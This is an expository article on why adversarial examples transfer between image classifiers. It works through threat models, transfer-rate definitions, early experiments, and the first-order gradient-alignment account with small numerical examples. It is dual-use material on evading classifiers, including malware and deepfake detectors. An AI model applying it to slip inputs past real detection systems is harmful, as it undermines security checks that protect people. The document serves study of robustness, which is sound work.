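# Why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers: the first-order account and gradient alignment

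## What is a transfer attack?

In a transfer attack, an attacker tries to fool one machine-learning model with an input designed to fool another. The attacker uses their own model, the surrogate model, to find a small change to an input that makes the surrogate give a wrong answer. They then submit the changed input, called an adversarial example, to the model they want to fool, the target model, whose parameters they do not know. Researchers have known since 2013 that adversarial examples often work on other models, even when the models differ in both design and training data.

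### Classifier, loss and input gradient

A classifier is a function that computes a score for each possible label of an input x and returns the label with the highest score. For an image, x is a list of pixel brightnesses. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters w to reduce a loss, ℓ(y, x, w), which measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

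Suppose an image has four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), with brightness between 0 and 1, and its true class is A. A simple classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −1, 1, −2) and adds the results, which gives a score of 0.5. A positive score means class A and a negative one means class B, so the classifier is right by a small margin. The logistic loss for an image of class A is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.47 here.

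The input gradient g is the list of derivatives of this loss with respect to each pixel, here (−0.76, 0.38, −0.38, 0.76). Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters and keeps the image fixed, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image. Darkening the first pixel raises the loss, and brightening the fourth raises it equally fast. Changes to the middle two pixels have half the effect. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, the image becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), the score drops to −0.1, the loss rises to 0.74 and the label flips to B. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 is a change of the same size but leaves the score at 0.5, because the effect depends on the direction of the change.

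### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls attacks that modify the inputs to a trained model evasion attacks. It classifies them separately from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data.

An evasion attack needs a limit on how much it can change the input, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would show nothing. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the maximum size of the change δ in some norm. The common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel; ℓ2, the Euclidean length of δ; and ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation in the four-pixel example measures 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.2 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ1. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a small digit image by the same 0.1 gives 0.1, 2.8 and 78.4, so a budget means little without the norm and the number of pixels. The norm also affects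 what kind of change an attack makes. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) describe ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as slightly altering all the pixels, which looks like blurring, and ℓ1 attacks as greatly altering a few, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its parameters, and can compute its input gradient directly, which a black-box attacker cannot do. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred methods, divides black-box attacks into three kinds. Score-based attacks query the target and use the scores it returns, decision-based attacks use only the labels it returns, and transfer-based attacks don't interact with the target until the attacker submits the finished adversarial example.

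The threat model for a transfer attack then runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, ideally from the same source.
2. They train a surrogate model on it, using the true labels. They do not ask the target for labels.
3. They compute a perturbation δ̂, within the budget, that raises the surrogate's loss on some input x. (A hat marks whatever belongs to the surrogate.)
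4. They apply x + δ̂, unchanged, to the target.

Demontis and colleagues followed this procedure with handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others, then attacked 1,000 test images. In the third step, they used the whole budget. An attacker could instead stop at the nearest point where the surrogate's label changes, but such an example only just fools the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that examples misclassified with higher confidence transfer better.

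This attacker knows more than the term "black-box" suggests. They know what the input features are and can sample from the right distribution, two assumptions that NIST lists as typical of "gray-box" attacks. Most of the literature on transfer still uses the term "black-box".

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. ("Targeted" refers to the chosen label, not to the target model.) *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the distinction disappears for classifiers with only two classes, such as malware detectors, because there is only one wrong label. The same survey cites a large 2017 experiment with many classes, in which Liu and colleagues found transferable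 untargeted examples easily, but targeted examples rarely made the target model give the chosen label. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) calls the success of targeted transfer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, "abysmally lower" than that of untargeted transfer, and adds that many studies therefore report only untargeted transfer. A high transfer rate thus usually shows that the target model often gave a wrong label, not that it gave the one the attacker chose.

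### Two ways of measuring transfer

Theoretical work mostly uses the loss, which is smooth and so can be analyzed with calculus. Demontis and colleagues define the transferability of an adversarial example as the target's loss on it, ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w). This loss can rise a lot without changing the predicted label. For example, if the target's probability for the correct label falls from 0.82 to 0.55, the loss triples from 0.2 to 0.6, but the correct label is still the most probable.

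Experiments usually report a transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, but researchers disagree on the denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides by only those that fooled it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) divides by the images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *TRS* (2021) counts an example as transferable only if both models are right on the clean image and wrong on the perturbed one. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) keeps those conditions but defines the rate as the probability that the attack fools the target, given that both models were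 right on the clean image and the attack fooled the surrogate.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Out of 1,000 images, both models classify the same 900 correctly and the other 100 wrongly. The attack fools the surrogate on 450 of the 900. The target misclassifies 180 of those 450, 20 of the 450 on which the attack failed against the surrogate, and still the original 100.

| What counts | Out of | Rate |
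|---|---|---|
| Target errs (Wang and colleagues) | all 1,000 adversarial examples | 30% |
| Target errs where it was right before (Mamede and colleagues) | the 900 it classified correctly | 22% |
| Both right before, both wrong after (*TRS*, read as a joint probability) | all 1,000 | 18% |
| The same event (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues) | the 450 on which the attack fooled the surrogate | 40% |

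Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object to the joint version because it mixes transfer with the accuracy of the models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. That seems right, but an attack that fools the surrogate on only a few easy images can score very well on the conditional version.

A transfer rate can depend heavily on whether it is measured over all images or only over those that fooled the surrogate. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size in every pixel, fools its surrogate, a ResNet-50 network, on 49.2% of images and a different network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. The benchmark has 1,000 images, so anywhere from 38 to 492 of them could have fooled both networks, and the transfer rate among those that fooled the surrogate could be anything from 8% to 100%. An iterated version of the attack fools the surrogate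 on 99.6% of images and VGG-16 on 36.5%, so the choice of denominator hardly matters there. Transfer rates can also include errors that the target would make without an attack. One model in the benchmark, trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, errs on 39.7% of examples from the iterated attack and on 40.6% from a variant that does much better against ordinary networks. It would probably have made most of those errors without an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by evaluating only on samples that every surrogate and every target classifies correctly before the attack.

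How a study combines results across surrogates can matter more than any of this. Mamede and colleagues attacked 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces. Averaged over surrogates, one standard attack had a success rate of 7.21%. The rate was 64.48% when they counted an image as a success if either of two attacks, on any eligible surrogate, produced an example that fooled the target. They excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. The higher rate assumes that the attacker happens to choose a successful surrogate and attack for every image where one exists.

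### Early history, 2013 to 2016

Attacks on simple classifiers predate the deep-learning boom. NIST traces them to work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. The experiments that established transfer came in the following decade and used models that are tiny by today's standards.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker could almost always evade a linear one by adding five to ten keywords. Evasion was only slightly less likely when the attacker instead planned the additions using a surrogate trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. The target had labelled those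 100 files, which is not allowed under the threat model above, but the true labels gave similar results because the target classified nearly all the files correctly.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and tested whether they carried over between networks. They looked for the smallest distortion that changed a network's label on MNIST digits, then showed the distorted digits to other networks. Examples made on a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time; in the other direction the figure was 6.6%. To test whether shared training data explained this, they split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Across the split, between 5.1% and 8.2% of examples transferred, compared with errors of 2.2% to 2.6%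 from random noise of about the same size. These rates were low, but the examples were minimal ones that barely fooled their own network. When the same distortions were enlarged to a standard size of 0.1 per pixel, the error across the split rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size still caused less than 3%, so the size of the distortions alone does not explain the errors.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether transfer was limited to neural networks. They trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST, each on five separate sets of 10,000 images, and measured transfer within each kind. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are linear, and at least 49% between neural networks. They then measured transfer between different kinds. A support vector machine misclassified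 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest target, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the surrogate. These percentages are not directly comparable with recent ones because the perturbations were large, up to 0.3 per pixel in the first experiment, which is nearly five times the 16/255 that Wang and colleagues now use. The paper is better known for its second half, on commercial classifiers, but that attack trains the surrogate by querying the target, which is a different threat model.

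### The puzzle

The four steps don't guarantee any of these results. Suppose the surrogate is the four-pixel classifier from earlier and the target has weights (1, −2, 2, −1). The target scores the original image at 0.4 (class A) and the perturbed image at −0.2 (class B), so the attack transfers. Now suppose the target has weights (1, 2, −1, 1) instead. It also classifies the original image correctly, with a score of 1.1, but the same perturbation raises the score to 1.4, which increases the target's confidence in the correct class.

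Both targets are possible, and the attacker cannot tell which one they face. For a small perturbation, the change in the target's loss is roughly δ̂ᵀg, the sum over pixels of each pixel's change times the derivative of the target's loss with respect to that pixel. The perturbation's size alone cannot explain the damage, because random noise did little in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. This leaves open why the target's loss rises when the attacker never sees its gradient g.

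## How does a first-order expansion give the rise in the target's loss?

An attacker chooses the perturbation δ̂ without seeing the target, but a first-order expansion can still estimate how much δ̂ raises the target's loss. In the formula Demontis and colleagues derived, the rise depends on the attacker's budget, how steep the target's loss is around the input, and how closely the direction of δ̂ matches the direction in which that loss rises fastest.

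### Expanding the target's loss

The derivation starts from Demontis and colleagues' measure of transferability, the target's loss on the adversarial example. Only the input varies here, so we can write this loss as ℓ(x + δ̂). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function near x with the flat surface that touches it at x:

ℓ(x + δ̂) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ̂ᵀg

The attacker contributes the second term, the loss increment Δℓ = δ̂ᵀg, and cannot affect the first, ℓ(x), which is the loss on the original image.

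The two four-pixel targets provide a check on this estimate. The surrogate's perturbation was δ̂ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The target with weights (1, −2, 2, −1) has the input gradient (−0.40, 0.80, −0.80, 0.40), so Δℓ = 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.24. Its actual loss rises by 0.29, from 0.51 to 0.80. The target with weights (1, 2, −1, 1) has the input gradient (−0.25, −0.50, 0.25, −0.25), so Δℓ = 0.025 − 0.05 − 0.025 − 0.025 = −0.075. Its actual loss changes by −0.067. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size in both cases, but its error grows with the size of the perturbation and the curvature of the loss.

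### What the attacker computes on the surrogate

So far δ̂ could be any perturbation. To get a formula in terms of the two models, we need to know which one the attacker picks. They want the perturbation within the budget that raises the surrogate's loss the most:

maximize ℓ(y, x + δ, ŵ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Maximizing the surrogate's loss within the budget generally has no exact solution for a neural network. But applying the same first-order expansion to the surrogate turns the problem into maximizing δᵀĝ within the same budget, which is easy to solve, with a solution that depends on the norm.

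δᵀĝ equals the length of δ times the length of ĝ times the cosine of the angle between them. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the attacker therefore maximizes it by giving δ the full length ε and pointing it in the direction of ĝ, so δ̂ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. This raises the surrogate's loss by ε‖ĝ‖₂.

An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximize each pixel's contribution independently. Pixel i contributes δᵢĝᵢ, which is largest when the attacker moves the pixel by the full ε in the direction of the derivative's sign. This gives δ̂ = ε sign(ĝ), and the contributions add up to ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, or ε‖ĝ‖₁.

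An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels at ε. Each unit of change to pixel i can raise the loss by |ĝᵢ|, so the attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest |ĝᵢ|. The loss then rises by ε‖ĝ‖∞.

In each case the limit is in one norm and the maximum involves another, called its dual. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, define the dual norm of a vector z as the largest value of zᵀv over all vectors v whose original norm is at most 1. This is the most that a linear function with gradient z can rise over a distance of 1, measured in the original norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other. In general, ℓq is the dual of ℓp when 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the maximum of δᵀĝ subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε is ε‖ĝ‖_q.

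More than one perturbation can be optimal. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) works out all the solutions to the opposite problem, lowering a function as fast as possible. If a pixel has a derivative of zero, then under an ℓ∞ limit any change to it within the budget is equally good. If several pixels tie for the largest derivative, then under an ℓ1 limit any split of the budget among them is equally good. These choices don't affect the surrogate's linearized loss, but they can affect transfer because the target may have different derivatives at the same pixels.

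The ℓ∞ solution is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It makes an adversarial example with only one gradient computation. The method is exact for logistic regression, because the perturbation that lowers the correct class's score the most also raises the loss the most. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and moving every pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method is only approximate for a neural network, but the same budget gave an error rate of 89.4% on one that classified all ten digits. These were white-box attacks, so they show that the linearized solution can be a strong attack on the model that supplied the gradient.

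*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a perturbation raises the loss much more than random noise does because the attacker fits each coordinate to the gradient, so the effects add up instead of canceling. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel has a magnitude of 0.01. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78. If the directions are random, the average effect is zero and its typical size is √784 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03. This would explain why random noise did so little in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

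### The closed form

We can now put the attacker's choice into the target's loss increment. For an ℓ2 limit, δ̂ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂, so

Δℓ = δ̂ᵀg = ε ĝᵀg / ‖ĝ‖₂

Multiplying and dividing by ‖g‖₂ gives

Δℓ = ε × ‖g‖₂ × ĝᵀg / (‖ĝ‖₂‖g‖₂) = ε S R

The gradient size S is the norm of the target's input gradient g, so it depends only on the target. Here that norm is ‖g‖₂, and for other limits on the perturbation it is the dual norm ‖g‖_q. The gradient alignment R is ĝᵀg / (‖ĝ‖₂‖g‖₂), the cosine of the angle between g and the surrogate's input gradient ĝ.

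A cosine is never more than 1, so Δℓ is at most ε‖g‖₂. A white-box attacker reaches this maximum because their surrogate is the target itself, so ĝ = g. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the white-box rise for any norm is ε‖g‖_q. R is the rise from the transfer attack divided by the rise from the white-box attack, which is how Demontis and colleagues present it in their conference slides. If R is 0.5, the transfer attack raises the target's loss half as much as a white-box attack with the same budget.

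A surrogate reaches the ceiling if its gradient at x points in the same direction as the target's, even if the two models disagree everywhere else. If the gradients are perpendicular, R is zero and the attack has no first-order effect on the target's loss. If R is negative, the attack lowers that loss. The four-pixel surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the first target's gradient and −0.36 with the second's. Reversing the perturbation would work better against the second target, but under the threat model the attacker has no information that would show this.

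*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) averages the same cosine over all test images to compare surrogates with the separate models that make up a distributed system. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) proposes a correction to the surrogate's gradient and uses a first-order expansion of an unseen target's loss to derive a condition under which the correction helps.

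### A worked example in three norms

Suppose an input has three features, the target's gradient there is g = (2, −1, 2), and the surrogate's is ĝ = (1, 4, 8). Increasing the first or third feature raises both models' losses, but increasing the second lowers the target's loss and raises the surrogate's. The budget is ε = 0.3.

The gradients g and ĝ have ℓ2 lengths of 3 and 9, and ĝᵀg = 2 − 4 + 16 = 14, so the cosine is 14/27, or 0.52. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker's perturbation is 0.3 × (1, 4, 8)/9 = (0.033, 0.133, 0.267). It raises the target's loss by 0.067 − 0.133 + 0.533 = 0.467. A white-box attacker would raise it by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The calculation works the same way for the other two norms.

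| Norm of the limit | Perturbation δ̂ | Rise from transfer | Rise from white-box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.033, 0.133, 0.267) | 0.467 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The ratio equals the cosine only under the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ1 limit, the transfer attack is as good as a white-box one, even though the gradients are almost 60 degrees apart. This is because the attack changes only the third feature, where the surrogate's derivative is largest, and that feature is also one of the target's two most sensitive.

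The rises in different rows can't be compared directly, because 0.3 is a much tighter limit in ℓ1 than in ℓ∞. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling an ℓp budget in proportion to d^(1/p), where d is the number of features, so that the typical change per feature stays the same. With budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 0.52 for ℓ2 and 0.9 for ℓ1, the white-box rises are much closer together, at 1.5, 1.56 and 1.8. Changing the budgets doesn't affect the ratios, because ε cancels.

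For any norm, the ratio of the transfer rise to the white-box rise is

δ̂ᵀg / (ε‖g‖_q)

Under an ℓ∞ limit, this ratio depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each feature weighted by the size of the target's derivative. In the example, the features where the signs agree account for 4 of the 5 units in ‖g‖₁, so the ratio is 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6. Because of the weighting, an attack can still work with the wrong sign on many pixels that barely affect the target's loss. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports an experiment on three networks, one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10, and ImageNet. Getting the signs right for the 30% of pixels with the largest derivatives was enough for a misclassification rate of about 70%.

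Under an ℓ1 limit, the ratio depends only on the feature where the surrogate's derivative is largest in size. It equals the size of the target's derivative at that feature divided by the size of the target's largest derivative, with a minus sign if the two models' derivatives there have opposite signs. The ratio can therefore change sharply when a different surrogate derivative becomes the largest. If we swap the surrogate's last two derivatives, so that ĝ = (1, 8, 4), the cosine drops to 0.07 and the ℓ∞ ratio stays at 0.6, because no sign has changed. But the ℓ1 attack now changes only the second feature, where the derivatives have opposite signs, so the ratio falls from 1.0 to −0.5 and the attack lowers the target's loss even though the cosine is positive.

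Demontis and colleagues say that their formula for R is exact at least for ℓ2, and that for other perturbations the definition "slightly changes". They also report the cosine for their malware experiments, where the attack has an ℓ1 limit. "Slightly" seems too weak given the example above, although three features are an extreme case. With thousands of pixels, the cosine and the ℓ∞ ratio will probably rise and fall together. The ℓ1 ratio is less likely to vary with them when the attack changes only one or a few features.

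### Why the surrogate's gradient size cancels

The formula contains the size of the target's gradient but not the surrogate's, because the attacker uses ĝ only to choose a direction and the budget sets the length. Multiplying every entry of ĝ by ten would leave the ℓ2 perturbation at (0.033, 0.133, 0.267) and would not change the signs of ĝ or the position of its largest entry. The size of g matters because g is the rate at which the target's loss changes with the input. If every entry of g were ten times larger, the same perturbation would raise the target's loss by 4.67 instead of 0.467.

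To first order, a surrogate with steep gradients is therefore no better than one with shallow gradients in the same directions. But a target with steep gradients is more vulnerable to every surrogate with a positive R. This is why Demontis and colleagues treat S as a measure of the target's own vulnerability and use R to compare surrogates for a given target.

The cancellation works only if the surrogate's gradient is large enough not to be rounded to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a CIFAR-10 classifier whose scores were so extreme that almost every entry of its computed input gradient was exactly zero. A standard iterative white-box attack had little success against it. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, restored the gradient, and the attack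 then succeeded far more often. An attacker who used such a classifier as a surrogate would have the same problem, because a vector of zeros has no direction.

### What the derivation assumes

Both gradients are evaluated at the same input. This matters when researchers report averages over a test set, as Demontis and colleagues do, because the average of the product S × R need not equal the product of the averages. Suppose that one image has S = 3 and R = 0.1, and another has S = 1 and R = 0.9. The average rise per unit of budget is 0.6, but multiplying the averages gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Multiplying the averages would overestimate the rise in this way if the images with the steepest loss also had the worst alignment.

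The loss also has to be differentiable. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives a rise of zero. Yet adversarial examples made on logistic regression easily fooled the decision tree of Papernot and colleagues, so the formula isn't useful for such targets.

The derivation puts no limits on feature values. Real pixels cannot go below black or above white, and Demontis and colleagues enforce this in their attacks. Suppose the third feature in the worked example starts at 0.9 and cannot exceed 1, and the attacker cuts off the excess. The ℓ2 transfer attack then raises the loss by 0.13 instead of 0.467. A white-box attacker who does the same raises it by 0.7, so the ratio of the two increases falls from 0.52 to 0.19, although neither gradient has changed.

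Limits on feature values change the ℓ1 attack even more. The malware data has binary features, which can each change by at most 1, so an attacker has to change 30 features to use a budget of 30. Even for images, putting the whole budget on one pixel quickly runs into the limit on its value. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) describes an improved ℓ1 attack that divides the budget evenly among several of the pixels with the largest derivatives and skips those that would leave the valid range.

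Finally, the derivation assumes that the attacker solves the linearized problem in one step. Demontis and colleagues instead use an iterative attack, which recomputes the surrogate's gradient after each step and typically needs about a hundred steps to converge. If the surrogate's loss is curved, the resulting δ̂ might not point along the gradient at x, and R then no longer gives the exact ratio. The expression δ̂ᵀg/(ε‖g‖_q) still works because it takes the perturbation as given and linearizes only the target's loss.

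### How the choice of loss affects S and R

The derivation does not assume a particular loss, but the value of S depends on which one is used. For their evasion attacks, Demontis and colleagues use ℓ = −y f(x), where the label y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the classifier's score. If the classifier is linear, this loss is linear too, so the expansion is exact. For the first four-pixel target, the score falls from 0.4 to −0.2, so the loss rises by 0.6, which equals δ̂ᵀg.

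Most neural networks train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, this is the logistic loss. Croce and Hein write out its input gradient, and in the two-class case their expression simplifies to

g = −(1 − p) × (gradient of the margin)

where the margin is the correct class's score minus the other class's. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 for a model that is undecided, 0.1 for one that is 90% confident, and 0.001 for one that is 99.9% confident. S can therefore be tiny just because the model is confident, even if a small perturbation would flip its decision.

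S can be a misleading measure of vulnerability. Multiplying the weights of the original four-pixel classifier by 10 leaves every decision unchanged, and moving each pixel by 0.1 still flips the label, so the rescaled classifier is exactly as easy to fool. But its score on the clean image rises from 0.5 to 5, which makes it more than 99% confident. S, in the ℓ1 norm that goes with an ℓ∞ limit, falls from 2.3 to 0.4, so the classifier looks almost six times less vulnerable. The formula gives a white-box rise of 0.04, but the loss actually rises by 1.31, because the gradient grows rapidly as the model's confidence drops.

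Real networks show a weaker version of this pattern. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) measured gradient sizes on training images. The average was 1.09 where the model's confidence in the correct class was between 90% and 95%, and 0.82 where it was between 98% and 99%. The factor 1 − p falls about fivefold between those two groups, so the gradients would have shrunk much more if nothing else affected them. The scores may change faster around the images the models are most confident about.

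Some measures avoid the problem. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) assesses robustness from the margin and a bound on how fast the scores can change. For attacks, Croce and Hein propose a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. Demontis and colleagues keep S but warn against comparing it between different learning algorithms. A linear model with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to fool.

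R is more robust to the choice of loss. With two classes, the factor 1 − p multiplies every entry of the target's gradient by the same positive number, which cancels in the cosine. The surrogate's factor cancels too, so R is the cosine between the gradients of the two margins. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with −y f(x) therefore leaves R unchanged.

This is not quite true with three or more classes, because the cross-entropy gradient mixes the directions toward all the wrong classes, weighting each by the probability the model gives that class. Suppose the correct class has a score of 2 and the two wrong ones have scores of 1 and 0.5. The weights on the wrong classes are then in the ratio 62 to 38. Multiplying all the scores by 10 makes the ratio more than 99 to 1, and the gradient turns toward the runner-up. If the directions toward the two wrong classes are perpendicular and equally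 steep before the rescaling, the cosine between the original and rescaled models' gradients is 0.86. The two models make identical decisions on every input, so some of the misalignment measured between multi-class models may come from differences in confidence.

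## How much gradient alignment does an attack need to change the target's decision?

To change the target's label, and not just raise its loss, an attack has to eliminate the target's margin m, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the target is close to linear around the input, the attack needs a budget equal to the white-box budget divided by the gradient alignment R.

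### The white-box budget divided by the cosine

For this calculation, let g be the gradient that reduces the margin fastest, rather than the gradient of the loss. (With two classes they point in the same direction.) A perturbation δ changes the margin of a linear target from m to m − δᵀg, so the label flips once δᵀg is larger than m. Under an ℓ2 limit, a white-box attacker moves straight along g and reduces the margin by ε‖g‖. A transfer attacker moves along the surrogate's gradient and reduces it by only ε‖g‖R. The budgets they need are therefore

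white-box: ε = m / ‖g‖

transfer: ε = m / (‖g‖R)

A cosine of 0.5 doubles the budget the attack needs, 0.1 multiplies it by ten, and 0.02 multiplies it by fifty. If R is zero or negative, no budget is large enough.

The first four-pixel target, with weights (1, −2, 2, −1), gives the original image a score of 0.4, which is its margin. The weights have a length of √10, or 3.16, so a white-box attack needs a perturbation of length 0.4/3.16 = 0.126. The surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the target's, so the transfer attack needs a length of 0.126/0.8 = 0.158. Along the surrogate's gradient, that perturbation is (−0.1, 0.05, −0.05, 0.1). Each of the four changes lowers the target's score by 0.1, and together they bring it to zero. The second target, whose gradient has a cosine of −0.36 with the surrogate's, keeps its label however far the attacker moves the image in this direction.

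Under other limits, the ratio δ̂ᵀg/(ε‖g‖_q) takes the place of the cosine, and the rest of the rule stays the same.

The rule also shows why an attacker should overshoot the surrogate's boundary. An attacker who stops at the boundary has used only the surrogate's white-box budget. If the target's white-box budget is the same, that is enough to change the target's decision only when R is 1, and with a cosine of 0.8 the attacker has to go 25% further. This fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose minimal distortions rarely transferred until they enlarged them.

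With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, and the nearest may not be the runner-up's. Suppose the runner-up trails the correct class by 1 in score and the gradient of that gap has length 2, while a third class trails by 1.5 with a gradient of length 5. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 0.3 away, so the third class is easier to reach. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this calculation into a white-box attack. The attack divides the score gap by the gradient's length for every wrong class, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats the calculation from there because real networks are not linear.

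The same three researchers later tested the geometry directly in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016). They searched a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The part of g that lies in such a subspace is about √(k/d) times as long as g, so the best direction inside it has a cosine of about √(k/d) with g. The rule therefore predicts a budget √(d/k) times the white-box one, or ten times as large if k is a hundredth of d and the cosine is 0.1. They tested four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet, with subspaces from a quarter of the dimensions down to a hundredth. The average budgets were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This supports dividing by the cosine over the tested range, which stops at cosines of about 0.1. It isn't evidence about transfer, because the searches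 used the target's own gradients.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports much smaller cosines in an experiment that looks like a counterexample. The experiment used five ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The cosine between two networks' gradients, averaged over the photographs, ranged from 0.01 for GoogLeNet with any of the ResNets to 0.04 for ResNet-101 with ResNet-152. The paper describes the gradients as almost orthogonal, yet untargeted attacks transferred easily.

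They measured a perturbation's size, or distortion, as its root mean square over all the values in the image, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Distortion is the ℓ2 norm divided by a constant, so it can replace ε in the rule.

| Perturbation | Distortion | Accuracy of the network attacked | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 23.5 to 23.7 | 1% to 5% | 7% to 25% |
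| Many steps, large | 22.5 to 23.8 | 0% | 5% to 39% |
| Many steps, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% | 84% to 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | n/a | 67% to 86% |

The size of the perturbation matters, because the same many-step method hardly transferred at a distortion near 1.25 but transferred well near 23. Its direction also matters, because noise of the same size was far less effective.

A cosine of 0.02 is small but well above chance. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions has a typical size of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. The measured averages are 4 to 16 times as large. Random cosines are as likely to be negative as positive, so averaging over 100 images would shrink them to about 0.0003, and even the 0.01 for GoogLeNet can't be a coincidence.

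### Does the rule fit these numbers?

If we take 1.25 as the white-box budget, the first-order account predicts less transfer than was observed. Dividing 1.25 by gradient cosines of 0.04 and 0.01 gives transfer budgets of 31 and 125, so attacks at a distortion of 23 should mostly have failed, but one-step attacks of that size succeeded on 75% to 93% of the photographs.

But smaller distortions than 1.25 can fool these networks. Liu and colleagues didn't penalize their optimizer for moving further from the original image, and its step size determined how far it went. DeepFool, which looks for a nearby boundary, fooled GoogLeNet with perturbations that averaged 0.0019 of the image's L2 norm. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of 130, that is a distortion of about 0.25.

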